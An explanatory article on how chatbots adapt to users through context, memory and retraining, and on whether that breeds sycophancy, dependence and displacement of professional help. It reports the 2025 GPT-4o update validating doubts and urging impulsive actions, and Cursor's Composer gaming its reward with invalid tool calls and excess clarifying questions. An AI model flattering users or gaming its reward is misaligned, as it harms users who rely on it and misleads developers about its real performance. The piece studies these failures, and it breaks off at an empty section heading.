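# Chatbots that learn from their users: mirroring, dependence and the displacement of professional help

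## How a chatbot changes through use

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are computer programs that answer written or spoken messages in ordinary language. Hundreds of millions of people use them to draft letters, write software and look things up, and some also discuss private troubles with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the company was seeing more people seek deeply personal advice than a year before.

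Companies adjust chatbots partly by how users react to them, and people often react well to agreement. One worry is that a chatbot adjusted this way might repeat users' own views back to them. Users might come to depend on it, and some might then never see the therapist, doctor or lawyer they would otherwise have gone to. Whether any of this happens depends first on how a chatbot "learns" from its users, because the word covers several quite different processes.

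### Weights, training and feedback

A chatbot uses a language model, a program that takes in text and calculates, piece by piece, what should come next. It does this with a very large set of learned numbers called weights. Answering a question does not change the weights, which stay fixed until the developer installs an updated version.

Developers set the weights before release. In pre-training, the model processes a vast amount of text over months, and the developer adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The resulting model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. Post-training shapes how it behaves as an assistant. OpenAI starts this stage by training the model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. Reinforcement learning follows. The model produces responses to a prompt, and the training software scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses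 more likely.

That score is the reward signal. OpenAI combines many such signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the finished chatbot as much as the choice of signals does.

Users can give feedback on a chatbot's replies by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or through what they do next, such as complaining, rephrasing the question or leaving. Critics of training on this feedback worry most about sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests support.

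### Three routes from use to behaviour

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot every evening about a quarrel with her sister over their father's care. On the first evening, the chatbot suggests that her sister may be exhausted too. The woman answers that she wanted support, not a lecture. Her complaint can affect later replies in three ways.

| Route | What changes | For whom | How fast | Who can inspect it | Who can undo it |
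|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one conversation | The text the model works from | This user, in this chat | At the next reply | The user, by scrolling up | The user, by opening a new chat |
| Across one user's conversations (memory) | Stored notes | This user, in later chats | During the chat or after background processing | The user, at least in part | The user, sometimes by several separate deletions |
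| Retraining | The weights | Everyone who gets the new version | Hours to months, depending on the developer | The developer, through tests | The developer, by restoring an earlier version |

**Within one conversation.** A model carries nothing over from one message to the next. Each time the woman sends a message, the software gives the model the conversation so far, or a recent part or summary of a long one, and that text now includes her complaint. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) observe in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* that models often revise their answers effectively after a follow-up of this kind, so the next reply will probably be warmer towards her. By the end of the evening, the chat may hold twenty messages of her account and none of her sister's, and the model will base every further reply on that text.

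The change is immediate, but *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that the improvement disappears once the feedback is no longer in the text. If she opens a new chat the next day with memory switched off, she may well read about her sister's exhaustion again. She can read nearly everything that produced the change, except the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company places before her first message.

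**Across one user's conversations.** Software with a memory feature stores facts or summaries about a user and adds them to the text of later conversations. The model's weights do not change. The mechanism is the same as within a single conversation, except that some of the text now consists of notes the user did not write.

ChatGPT's notes have become steadily more automatic. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 2024 version mostly saved notes when given a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025 the company added a background process that compiles notes from past chats without being asked, and the 2026 version also updates them as time passes, so that a planned trip becomes a past one. By the second week, the notes on the woman might include that her sister does not help with their father. ChatGPT would then use one side's account of a quarrel as plain background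 in later chats.

Claude's software saves notes by topic during a chat. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists the people in a user's life among the things the software saves, but health and other sensitive subjects are left out unless the user turns them on. Under those rules, the software could save notes about the woman's sister from the first evening. If the woman mentions that she is being treated for depression, the software leaves that out by default.

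Users can inspect these notes in both products. Anthropic says that Claude's settings page lists everything Claude remembers and lets the user edit or delete each topic. But OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT's summary may leave out details and that the list of sources under a reply may not show every factor behind it. In both products, a note can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. ChatGPT's option "Don't mention this again" reduces later references without removing the source. A user who wants no notes from a conversation can hold it in a temporary chat (ChatGPT) or an incognito chat (Claude).

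**Retraining** on the evening chats can affect people who had no part in them. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations, unless they opt out. The opt-out covers new conversations, but if the woman presses thumbs-up on the reply that finally took her side, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation even though she has opted out. Anthropic also stores the whole conversation when a user rates a reply, and it excludes incognito chats from training. OpenAI may also train on information remembered from personal accounts while the relevant setting is on.

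One thumbs-up among millions will hardly matter, but many together might. If enough users reward replies that side with them in family quarrels, and the developer counts those ratings heavily enough, the next version will side with users more readily. It would do so even with a man in another country who is asking about his brother for the first time, and he would have no notes to open and no setting to switch off. The developer can test the new version, but nobody can read what it learned by looking at its weights, as the woman can by reading her notes. The developer can also restore an earlier version, which took OpenAI about 24 hours when it withdrew a sycophantic update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025.

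Kleine Buening and colleagues built a method that needs no ratings and trains only on the user's next message. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. The software computes how probable each word of the original reply was, and how probable it would have been if the model had already seen the complaint. The difference between the two log-probabilities is the training signal, so words that the complaint makes less probable become less likely in future replies. Applied to the quarrel, the method would presumably make the sentence about the sister's exhaustion less likely, whether or not the sister was exhausted, because the signal comes only from the woman's reaction.

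### Does a chatbot "continually improve from user interactions"?

Descriptions of chatbots often include a phrase like this, but it fits each route badly in a different way. Within one conversation, the chatbot adapts continually, but nothing accumulates. With memory, it accumulates information about one person and becomes better suited to that person. OpenAI evaluates its memory system on whether ChatGPT carries facts forward, follows preferences and stays up to date, but a chatbot could do all of that perfectly and still give the woman bad advice about her sister.

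Retraining makes lasting, general changes to a chatbot, but usually in steps. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year in ChatGPT. According to *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces*, an issue of the technology newsletter Gradient Flow, a model largely stops learning once a company deploys it. Some systems in other fields do learn while running. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes health apps in which an algorithm decides whether to send a phone notification, observes the person's response and adjusts its next decision. Such an algorithm chooses from a short list of actions, so it is much easier to update safely than a chatbot, which could write almost anything.

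A single round of training on real conversations can improve a chatbot. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a mid-sized open model on about 14,000 conversations, and its score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of how often a model's replies beat reference replies. It also improved on their other tests. A smaller model rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on the same benchmark but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard mathematics and coding prompts.

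Training over many rounds gives different results. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran very small models through 127 simulated working lives of up to a year. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day, and each night the software trained a small set of add-on weights on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Models that judged their own work improved and then got worse. In one version, a separate program judged the attempts from simulated shoppers' reactions but misclassified polite resignation as success, and performance collapsed after the first night in three of five lives. With a more careful program, performance in four of five lives stayed for two weeks close to the level reached by training on true outcomes, then declined too.

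In Kongsilp's customer-service test, which produced the finding most relevant to personal advice, the simulated customers could not see whether the model had completed their task. The program classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the lessons it passed on were failures for which the customer had thanked the model. The test used tiny models and artificial users, and a large developer screens its updates far more heavily. But at any scale, a user's reaction cannot contain information the user never had. The woman, for example, may thank the chatbot tonight for advice whose effect on her family she will not know for a year.

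In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with fixed weights learned through memory. Their feedback could be as little as one bit per task, but that bit recorded whether the final database matched the correct one. Advice about a family quarrel can't be checked against a correct result in this way. The claim that ChatGPT continually improves is therefore defensible if "continually" means "in successive releases" and "improves" means "does better on what the developer measures".

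### Which systems of 2026 update their weights

The clearest case of frequent updating is Cursor's Composer, a programming tool. Its developers retrain it on user reactions and can release new weights as often as every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Inc. Russia describes a start-up, Trajectory, whose platform retrains openly available models on feedback from clients' applications. Its clients include Harvey and Rogo, which use it for contract analysis and company valuation. ChatGPT's weights also change partly through use, but only when OpenAI releases a new version. The memory functions of ChatGPT and Claude store notes without changing the weights.

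Elon Musk has promised weekly improvements to his chatbot Grok. Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live*, a vendor's blog post, takes this as a sign that the model adapts to usage, but that is a guess, because a company can release a new version every week without training it on users' conversations.

Gradient Flow counts more than 20 start-ups built around some form of learning after release. It expects routine weight updates to take hold first where feedback is clear, as in coding, where a program either compiles or fails. The fastest known retraining happens in work where mistakes in what a model learns tend to be noticed. The woman's chatbot, by contrast, adapts to her quickly through context and notes, while its weights change much later.

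### The worry as five claims

The worry about chatbots that learn from their users consists of five linked claims, and each can be true even if the next is false.

1. **User signals change models.** Ratings and conversations alter what later versions write. This could be true and mostly beneficial, since users also object to wrong answers and ignored instructions.
2. **Those signals favour mirroring**, which means giving back a user's own tone, beliefs, mood or view of a situation. The chatbot might echo everything the woman thinks about her sister, and she might find that dull and write less.
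3. **Mirroring increases dependence**, that is, reliance that a person finds hard to reduce and that harms their functioning, judgement or relationships. She might be unable to get through an evening without the chat and still see a counsellor every week.
4. **Dependence displaces professional help.** Displacement means that she forgoes or delays help she would have sought had the chatbot not been available. A company could miss this entirely, because its records contain conversations and not the appointments that nobody made.
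5. **Monitoring would reveal it.** If this is false, a low count of troubling conversations is weak evidence about how many people went without a therapist.

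## What companies do with user feedback and conversations

OpenAI and Cursor have both published accounts of how users' reactions changed a model already in use. In both cases, the training had effects the developers did not want. These accounts leave little doubt that user signals change models, which is the first of the five claims. They are weaker evidence for the second claim, that the signals favour mirroring, because OpenAI changed several things at once and Cursor works in a field where agreement matters less.

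### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident. Staff watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, 28 April, they began to restore the earlier version.

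In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI said the updated model had done worse than flatter people. It had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. If the woman quarrelling with her sister had written to ChatGPT that weekend, its replies might have made her angrier and encouraged her to send a message she would regret.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback and memory, and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also says that user ratings sometimes favour more agreeable replies, which probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had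 no evidence that it does so broadly.

This episode does not prove that thumbs-up buttons make chatbots sycophantic, though people often cite it as proof. OpenAI called its assessment early, and in neither of its two accounts did it explain what the primary signal measured or how much weight each signal had. Nor did it describe a test in which it removed only the ratings. In the first account, OpenAI also described thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, so ratings of some kind may have influenced earlier versions without the same result.

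OpenAI had run four kinds of check before the release, and none of them stopped it.

| Check | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results, but no test tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that blocked the launch |
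| A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new model | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | The users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model feels in conversation | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the fault because it partly measured what the training had rewarded. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should earn more of them in a test, whether or not its advice is better. The expert testers were more likely to notice the fault, since their job was to judge the model by OpenAI's written principles rather than by whether they enjoyed the chat. Some of them worried about the change in tone and style.

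OpenAI also had researchers working on mirroring and emotional reliance, but it admitted that this work was not yet part of its checks before deployment. The company therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a few people's unease. It gave more weight to the numbers and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to make sycophancy tests part of deployment, release some updates to volunteers first, announce even subtle changes and explain the known limitations of its updates. In its first statement, the company had also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let people choose among several default personalities.

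Outsiders cannot easily tell how far OpenAI has kept these promises. Anyone can check whether an update comes with a list of limitations, or whether ChatGPT offers a choice of personalities. But if OpenAI holds back a model because its testers find it too agreeable, the public will learn of it only if the company or a leaker discloses it. OpenAI has since published figures on emotional reliance, so it now measures the problem in some form, but the figures do not show how bad a result would have to be to stop a release.

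### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's engineers routinely use user reactions to train their models. Jackson and colleagues, who described the method in March 2026, used it first on Tab and then on Composer, both Cursor models. Simulated programming tasks had already worked well for training, but the engineers found the person giving the instructions much harder to simulate than the computer, so they turned to real users.

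In each cycle, software in the editor first records how programmers respond to Composer's work. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from these interactions and condenses them into reward signals. The training software then calculates how to adjust all the model's weights. Engineers run the adjusted model through a set of tests, including their own benchmark, CursorBench, and release it if it has not become significantly worse at anything. The five-hour cycle helps because training is more reliable when the data come from the same version of the model that is being adjusted. With data from an older version, training is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Each cycle needs so much data because the signal is noisy either way.

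The engineers A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the engineers don't report the number of users or a margin of error. How often edits stay in the code is still more informative than a thumbs-up, because a programmer who keeps code has usually found some use for it.

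Composer also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. To read a file or run a command, the model writes a tool call, an instruction in a fixed format that other software carries out. At first, the engineers threw away every training example with an invalid tool call, so an invalid call earned no score, while a real attempt at a hard task would probably have earned a bad one. Training therefore made invalid calls more likely on tasks where Composer tended to fail, until the engineers began to count them as failures.

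A subtler problem arose because part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer could not be penalized for code it didn't write, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some of these questions were useful, since a programmer's request can be ambiguous. But the reward never penalized asking too many, and the rate of edits would have dropped steeply if the engineers had not noticed the decline in their monitoring and changed the reward.

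Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch in live training than in a simulation, because people trying to finish their work complain, while a simulated test just records a higher score. They see each trick as a bug report, and argue that a higher reward means a better model as long as the reward captures what users want.

That condition is much harder to meet in personal conversations. Cursor usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, whereas the results of personal advice may take months to appear. A programmer also gains nothing from hearing that broken code works, but the woman gains something, at least for the evening, from hearing that she is right about her sister.

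The tricks themselves could carry over more easily to chatbots that give personal advice. A remark about the sister's exhaustion, like a risky edit, may help but may also draw a complaint. A sympathetic question is safer. If a company trained a chatbot on users' reactions to personal advice, the model could end up asking users how they feel about everything and never telling them anything unwelcome. Cursor's engineers spotted their version of this problem because they could count edits and knew roughly how many to expect, but nobody knows how often a chatbot should disagree with someone about their family.

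The engineers expect feedback on Composer to become rarer and clearer as it takes on longer tasks, because users will then judge a finished result rather than a single edit. The equivalent for personal advice would be asking people months later how things turned out. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction is similar, but the company did not explain how it would measure that satisfaction.

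### Paid reviewers and Project Lily

A company can also ask someone other than the user to judge a reply. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the technology news site 404 Media, revealed that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies in real conversations. The investigation drew on leaked internal documents and real user prompts. The contractors sometimes see whole conversations. One of their aims is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, which is urgent for OpenAI because several lawsuits allege that GPT-4o's sycophancy contributed to users' suicides.

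For each conversation, a reviewer summarises what the user was trying to do and scores several possible replies from one to seven, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*. Under the guidelines, reviewers should favour restrained, professional language with fewer emojis and less "AI-speak", and mark down replies in which ChatGPT claims to have had experiences. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* lists "I found some information" as acceptable and "I know what that's like" as unacceptable. A friend would often say the second phrase to someone in distress, so this rule would change personal conversations more than most.

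Reviewers have a clear advantage over users in judging sycophancy because the flattery is not aimed at them. A user who describes a quarrel with her sister may press thumbs-up because the reply took her side. A reviewer who reads the same chat can see that only one sister gave her account, and has instructions to look for blind agreement.

But the stranger knows no more about the other sister than the chatbot does. Tom's Hardware reports that reviewers flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade factual accuracy, and that their work is separate from OpenAI's checks for people who might hurt someone. So the ratings mostly concern how ChatGPT answers. A reply could be sober, professional and free of emojis, and still accept all the woman's assumptions. One reviewer also complained that the guidelines keep changing and sometimes contradict each other, which would make the scores less consistent.

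It is also unclear how well Project Lily works. According to The Insider, a Russian news outlet, the leaked material does not identify the model that the reviewers are helping to train, so outsiders cannot easily compare its behaviour before and after the training. The project is good evidence that OpenAI was still trying to reduce sycophancy more than a year after the GPT-4o update, though we cannot tell from it how much sycophancy remained.

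The reviewers' work reduces users' privacy. Reviewers do not see usernames, and software removes details such as names, addresses and phone numbers before they read a chat. OpenAI concedes that this filter can miss unusual identifying details, particularly in short conversations. Each chat also comes with a summary of the user's memories, which can include a location. A neighbour might recognise a family from a quarrel over a father's care and the name of a town.

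Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep a conversation secret, apparently without realising that a person might read it. When 404 Media asked whether OpenAI had ever explicitly told users about the contractors, the company did not answer directly. After publication, it pointed to a page that says humans may review content to improve the models. In Europe, the duty to inform users would probably fall on OpenAI rather than on the firms that recruit and pay the reviewers. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that the EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that this duty falls on the company that collects the data.

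Other companies use human reviewers too. Anthropic confirmed this to 404 Media and says it first removes account identifiers such as email addresses. Google has disclosed a similar process. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that contractors who work on personalising Meta's AI may see certain personal information.

### Consent settings

One setting mostly determines whether a personal conversation can reach a reviewer or be used for training. In ChatGPT, it is called "Improve the model for everyone". OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that it is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. Users can switch it off under "Data controls" in the settings menu. People who use ChatGPT without an account can also switch it off, but only for the browser they are using. By default, OpenAI does not train on conversations from its business, education and healthcare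 plans.

Switching the setting off has less effect than many users might expect:

- Earlier conversations remain eligible for human review, as International Business Times reports.
- It does not cover sharing for voice conversations, which has a separate control.
- It does not cover sessions in Daybreak, an OpenAI programme that gives users access for sensitive cybersecurity work.
- It has no connection with memory. A user who turns memory off may think that ChatGPT no longer keeps anything for later use, but OpenAI can still train on the chats.

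Because of the exception for rated replies, OpenAI's training data from people who have opted out consist mostly of conversations that pleased or annoyed them enough to rate a reply.

In 2025, Anthropic began asking users on its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their chats (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to decide, and after that date they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. If a user agrees, Anthropic keeps new chats and reopened old ones for up to five years, instead of 30 days. It does not use deleted chats in future training. These terms do not cover its business, government or education services.

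Observers disagree about whether this counts as opting in. According to Anthropic's summary of its privacy policy, the company may use chats "if you choose to allow us to", and International Business Times contrasts this with OpenAI's default. Wheeler (2025), who tracks changes in terms of service for Open Terms Archive, describes the policy as opt-out in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. She points out that Anthropic previously trained on chats only if users turned the setting on, whereas the new policy allows training unless they turn it off.

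Both descriptions are partly right. Claude's users have to deal with the question, while a ChatGPT user may never see the setting. But if Wheeler's reading is correct, people who click through the screen without changing anything have also agreed, so the users who "opted in" include many who gave it no thought.

### A proposal to train on users' histories

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta and Johns Hopkins University propose training chatbots on what people write in ordinary conversations and what their past chats reveal about them. They call this reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). They worked with WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT.

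Researchers first used GPT-4o to sort users' messages by type. About 27% were opening requests, 40% were new requests, and another 27% repeated an earlier request with some feedback, such as asking for more creative ideas. Only 1.25% expressed praise, because satisfied people often leave without saying so. A company that learns from what users write therefore learns far more from complaints than from praise.

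Jin and colleagues also found that, in a sample of 5,000 users, 84.5% preferred a serious, formal tone and only 4.9% a casual, friendly and humorous one. This is some evidence against the idea that user signals must push chatbots towards acting like a warm friend. But a person who wants a formal tone may still want agreement, and people who use ChatGPT for essays and code may want something different from those who write about their families.

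RLHI turns these conversations into pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. A model first reads a user's past messages and writes a profile of up to five points on how that person likes the assistant to respond. The researchers then build the pairs in two ways.

**User-guided rewrites** start from a user's complaint or correction. The model rewrites its earlier reply to address it, and the rewrite becomes the preferred reply. A separate program, called a reward model, scores the rewrite using the user's profile, and the researchers discard any rewrite that scores lower than the original.

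**User-based rewards** don't require the user to complain. The model writes 64 replies to a request, and the reward model scores each one based on the user's profile. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies form the preference pair.

The training then compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting version. For a reply y, a conversation x and a profile p, let

r(y) = log π(y | x, p) − log π₀(y | x, p)

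where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the reply, and π₀ is the probability that the frozen copy gives to it. The training adjusts the weights to increase the average of

log σ( β · ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) ) )

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply the training responds to a preference. For each reply, the expression uses the ratio of the model's probability to the frozen copy's. It rises when this ratio grows for the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

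If the researchers applied this to the woman's complaint on the first evening, the model would rewrite its reply in response, and her profile might soon include a preference for supportive answers. The reward model would then judge the rewrite partly by that profile. Under the rewriting instructions, the model must keep to safety and ethical guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise, but it does not have to consider whether the user's complaint is fair.

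The main test used 100 WildChat users. Jin and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had OpenAI's o3 model compare its replies with ChatGPT's original ones. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each version won when it also had the user's profile.

| Version | Fit to the user | Following instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 39.8 | 29.2 | 31.3 |
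| Trained on rewrites made without the user's feedback | 54.6 | 40.4 | 47.3 |
| Trained with a reward model that ignored profiles | 54.2 | 42.8 | 48.4 |
| RLHI, user-guided rewrites | 62.5 | 44.5 | 54.9 |
| RLHI, user-based rewards | 62.3 | 44.7 | 52.5 |

More than two thirds of the overall improvement came from training that used no feedback or profile from the user. Adding that information mainly improved fit to the user. The pattern was similar on AlpacaEval 2.0, where training with user-based rewards raised the model's score from 20.9 to 77.9, and training with a reward model that ignored profiles raised it to 77.0. Both RLHI versions also followed instructions slightly less well when given a profile.

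In a separate test on reasoning, simulated users pointed out which step of a mathematical solution was wrong without correcting it. Training on these hints raised the average score across four benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8. That is encouraging for training on user feedback, but unlike complaints about personal advice, these hints were based on human judgements of which steps were correct.

None of these tests measured sycophancy or included the original users' opinions of the replies. Instead, the o3 model guessed how each user would rate a reply. Ten human participants made the same kind of guess and preferred the RLHI versions to the original Llama model about 73% of the time. A version that flattered users skilfully might have done well on both measures.

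The training data also differed from live use because the users' complaints were about text that the model in training had not written. The researchers had replaced ChatGPT's answers with replies from Llama to avoid training on ChatGPT's output. User-guided rewrites gained 23.4 points on the user-based test with filtering but only 2.5 without it, because real conversations contain many poor prompts and some harmful or inconsistent feedback.

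Some of the filters removed the users most relevant to concerns about dependence. The researchers excluded conversations of more than ten turns to keep the data focused. They also excluded users with more than 100 conversations, who were often automated programs. Someone who started one conversation with a chatbot every evening would pass that limit in under four months. The results therefore provide very little evidence about how RLHI would affect long conversations or heavy users.

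Jin and colleagues believe the largest gains would come from an online loop, in which a model in public use keeps learning from its own conversations. They recommend this but did not try it. One of their methods uses a technique with "online" in its name, but there the word means only that the model writes new replies to a fixed set of user messages during training.

In a live loop, each new profile would come from conversations with a model that earlier profiles had already shaped, a problem that fixed data cannot reveal. If the model learned that the woman wanted support and gave it to her, she would complain less, and her next profile would probably list support again. She would have few chances to find out whether some disagreement would also have helped her, and the developer would see only that she complained less.

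## Why training on approval can favour agreement

A developer can end up with a flattering chatbot without wanting one. The argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Users rate agreeable replies somewhat higher than equally good replies that disagree with them.
2. Training raises the share of highly rated replies.
3. The share of agreeable replies therefore grows, unless another signal opposes it.

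The preference for agreement can be slight, and users need not be aware of it. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that people comparing pairs of replies were more likely to choose one that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) offer two explanations for this finding in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or training on people's judgements of replies). A rater may like a supportive reply without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same mistaken belief and reward the reply that repeats it.

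If shared mistakes matter much, ratings should be most biased when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it. Thumbs buttons collect ratings from the person who wrote the message, so the woman herself rates the replies about her sister.

### From ratings to probabilities

If developers trained only for reward, the model would end up giving the single highest-scoring reply to each message. They usually restrain the training by charging for every departure from the old model. For each message, the training then maximises

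average reward − β × divergence from the old model

The divergence is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the replies that the new model would write. Its full name is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best possible result for a message x is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the old probability of a reply y, π is its new probability and r is its reward. Z(x) is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A reply's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β).

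When the total is as high as possible, moving a little probability from one reply to another cannot raise it, so r − β log(π/π₀) must be the same for every reply. Solving for π gives the formula.

β sets how much a difference in reward counts. If two replies were equally likely before training and one earns β more reward than the other, it becomes about 2.7 times as likely. When β is small, even slight differences in ratings change the model a great deal. Shapira and colleagues write the formula with exp(βr), so their β is the inverse of this one, and a larger value means stronger training.

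### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 40% of a chatbot's replies to people in family quarrels agree with the user before training. User feedback gives an agreeing reply 0.10 more reward than a disagreeing one. A second signal, perhaps scores from reviewers who look out for flattery, gives it 0.15 less. β is 0.05. The developer gives user feedback a weight of w and the second signal a weight of 1 − w, so the total advantage of agreeing is

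d = 0.10w − 0.15(1 − w)

Training multiplies the odds of agreement, which start at 40 to 60, by exp(d/β).

| Weight on user feedback (w) | Advantage of agreeing (d) | Odds multiplied by | Agreeing share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.150 | 0.05 | 3% |
| 0.3 | −0.075 | 0.22 | 13% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 40% |
| 1 | +0.100 | 7.39 | 83% |

Users have the same mild preference for agreement in every row. Only the developer's weighting, w, changes, and agreement starts to grow once w passes 0.6. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update in a similar way.

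β matters as much as the weights. With user feedback alone, the agreeing share would reach 64% if β were 0.10 and 99% if it were 0.02.

Small effects can also build up over several releases. At w = 0.7, one round of training raises the agreeing share from 40% to 52%. If the developer starts the next round from that model and penalises departures from it, the share rises to 64%, and a third round raises it to 75%. The increases would not build up if the developer went back to the original model each time.

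### When agreement rises and when it falls

In the example, all agreeing replies earn the same reward, but in practice rewards vary from reply to reply. Shapira and colleagues proved when agreement rises under this variation. They define sycophancy narrowly, as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Their results therefore apply better to a user who thinks that muscle turns into fat than to a family quarrel, which has no agreed right answer. The mathematics would work for any kind of reply, though.

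Theorem 1 is exact at any strength of training. It states that training raises agreement on a message if and only if the average of exp(r/β) is higher over the old model's agreeing replies than over its correcting replies. The size of the change also depends on p(1 − p), where p is the share of the old model's replies that agreed. If the old model almost never agreed with a certain mistake, training has little agreement to amplify.

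Comparing average rewards is enough to predict whether weak training will increase agreement (Theorem 2). The comparison can mislead when training is strong, because the exponential gives a few very high-scoring replies most of the influence. Suppose that every agreeing reply scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.5, so weak training increases it. Strong training favours the corrections that score 5, so agreement falls. Strong training can also increase agreement when agreeing replies have the lower average, if a few of them score very high.

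Theorem 3 extends the result to best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N replies and the software shows the user only the one with the highest score. The model's weights do not change, but agreement still rises if agreeing replies are common enough among the highest-scoring ones.

Theorems 4 and 5 connect the rewards to raters' choices. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between two replies. In the most common version, the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two replies' scores represents the log-odds that people prefer the first to the second. If people's choices fit this model exactly, agreement earns a higher average reward than correction precisely when the average log-odds of people preferring an agreeing reply to a correction are above zero.

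This is not guaranteed even when agreeing replies win most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat corrections 60% of the time, but the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing replies then win 54% of all comparisons but still earn a lower average reward than corrections, because the fawning reply lowers the average by more than the other nine raise it.

If people's choices fit the pattern only roughly, Theorem 5 guarantees agreement a higher average reward if the average log-odds of the agreeing reply winning exceed a margin of ε / (δ(1 − δ)). Here ε is the reward model's average error on these comparisons, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of 2 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, agreeing replies would need to have about a 56% chance of winning each comparison.

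Under the remedy in Theorem 6, the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two averages in Theorem 1, or zero if that is negative. Of all the ways to stop training from increasing agreement, this one changes the trained model least. In the worked example with user feedback alone, the penalty would be 0.10, which cancels the users' bonus for agreement. But the developer would need to know which beliefs are false and have software that reliably detects agreement, which is often implicit. Shapira and colleagues did not test the remedy, and they warn that a model may learn to exploit a detector's errors.

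The proofs assume unlimited data and training that reaches the best possible result. To see how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues used quiz questions in which the user either suggests an answer or challenges the model's first one. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. They scored all 128 with public reward models built from human comparisons. The replies written to support the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

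Corrections scored at least as well as agreement on 60–70% of the questions, so human feedback does not always reward agreement. As N grew, best-of-N selection made replies more sycophantic on questions where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic where corrections did. In a separate comparison, a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

The 30–40% figure may partly reflect style, since replies written to support the user probably also sounded more encouraging. It also comes from questions with known answers, and a preference for accuracy would probably limit agreement less in personal advice.

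### An experiment with simulated users

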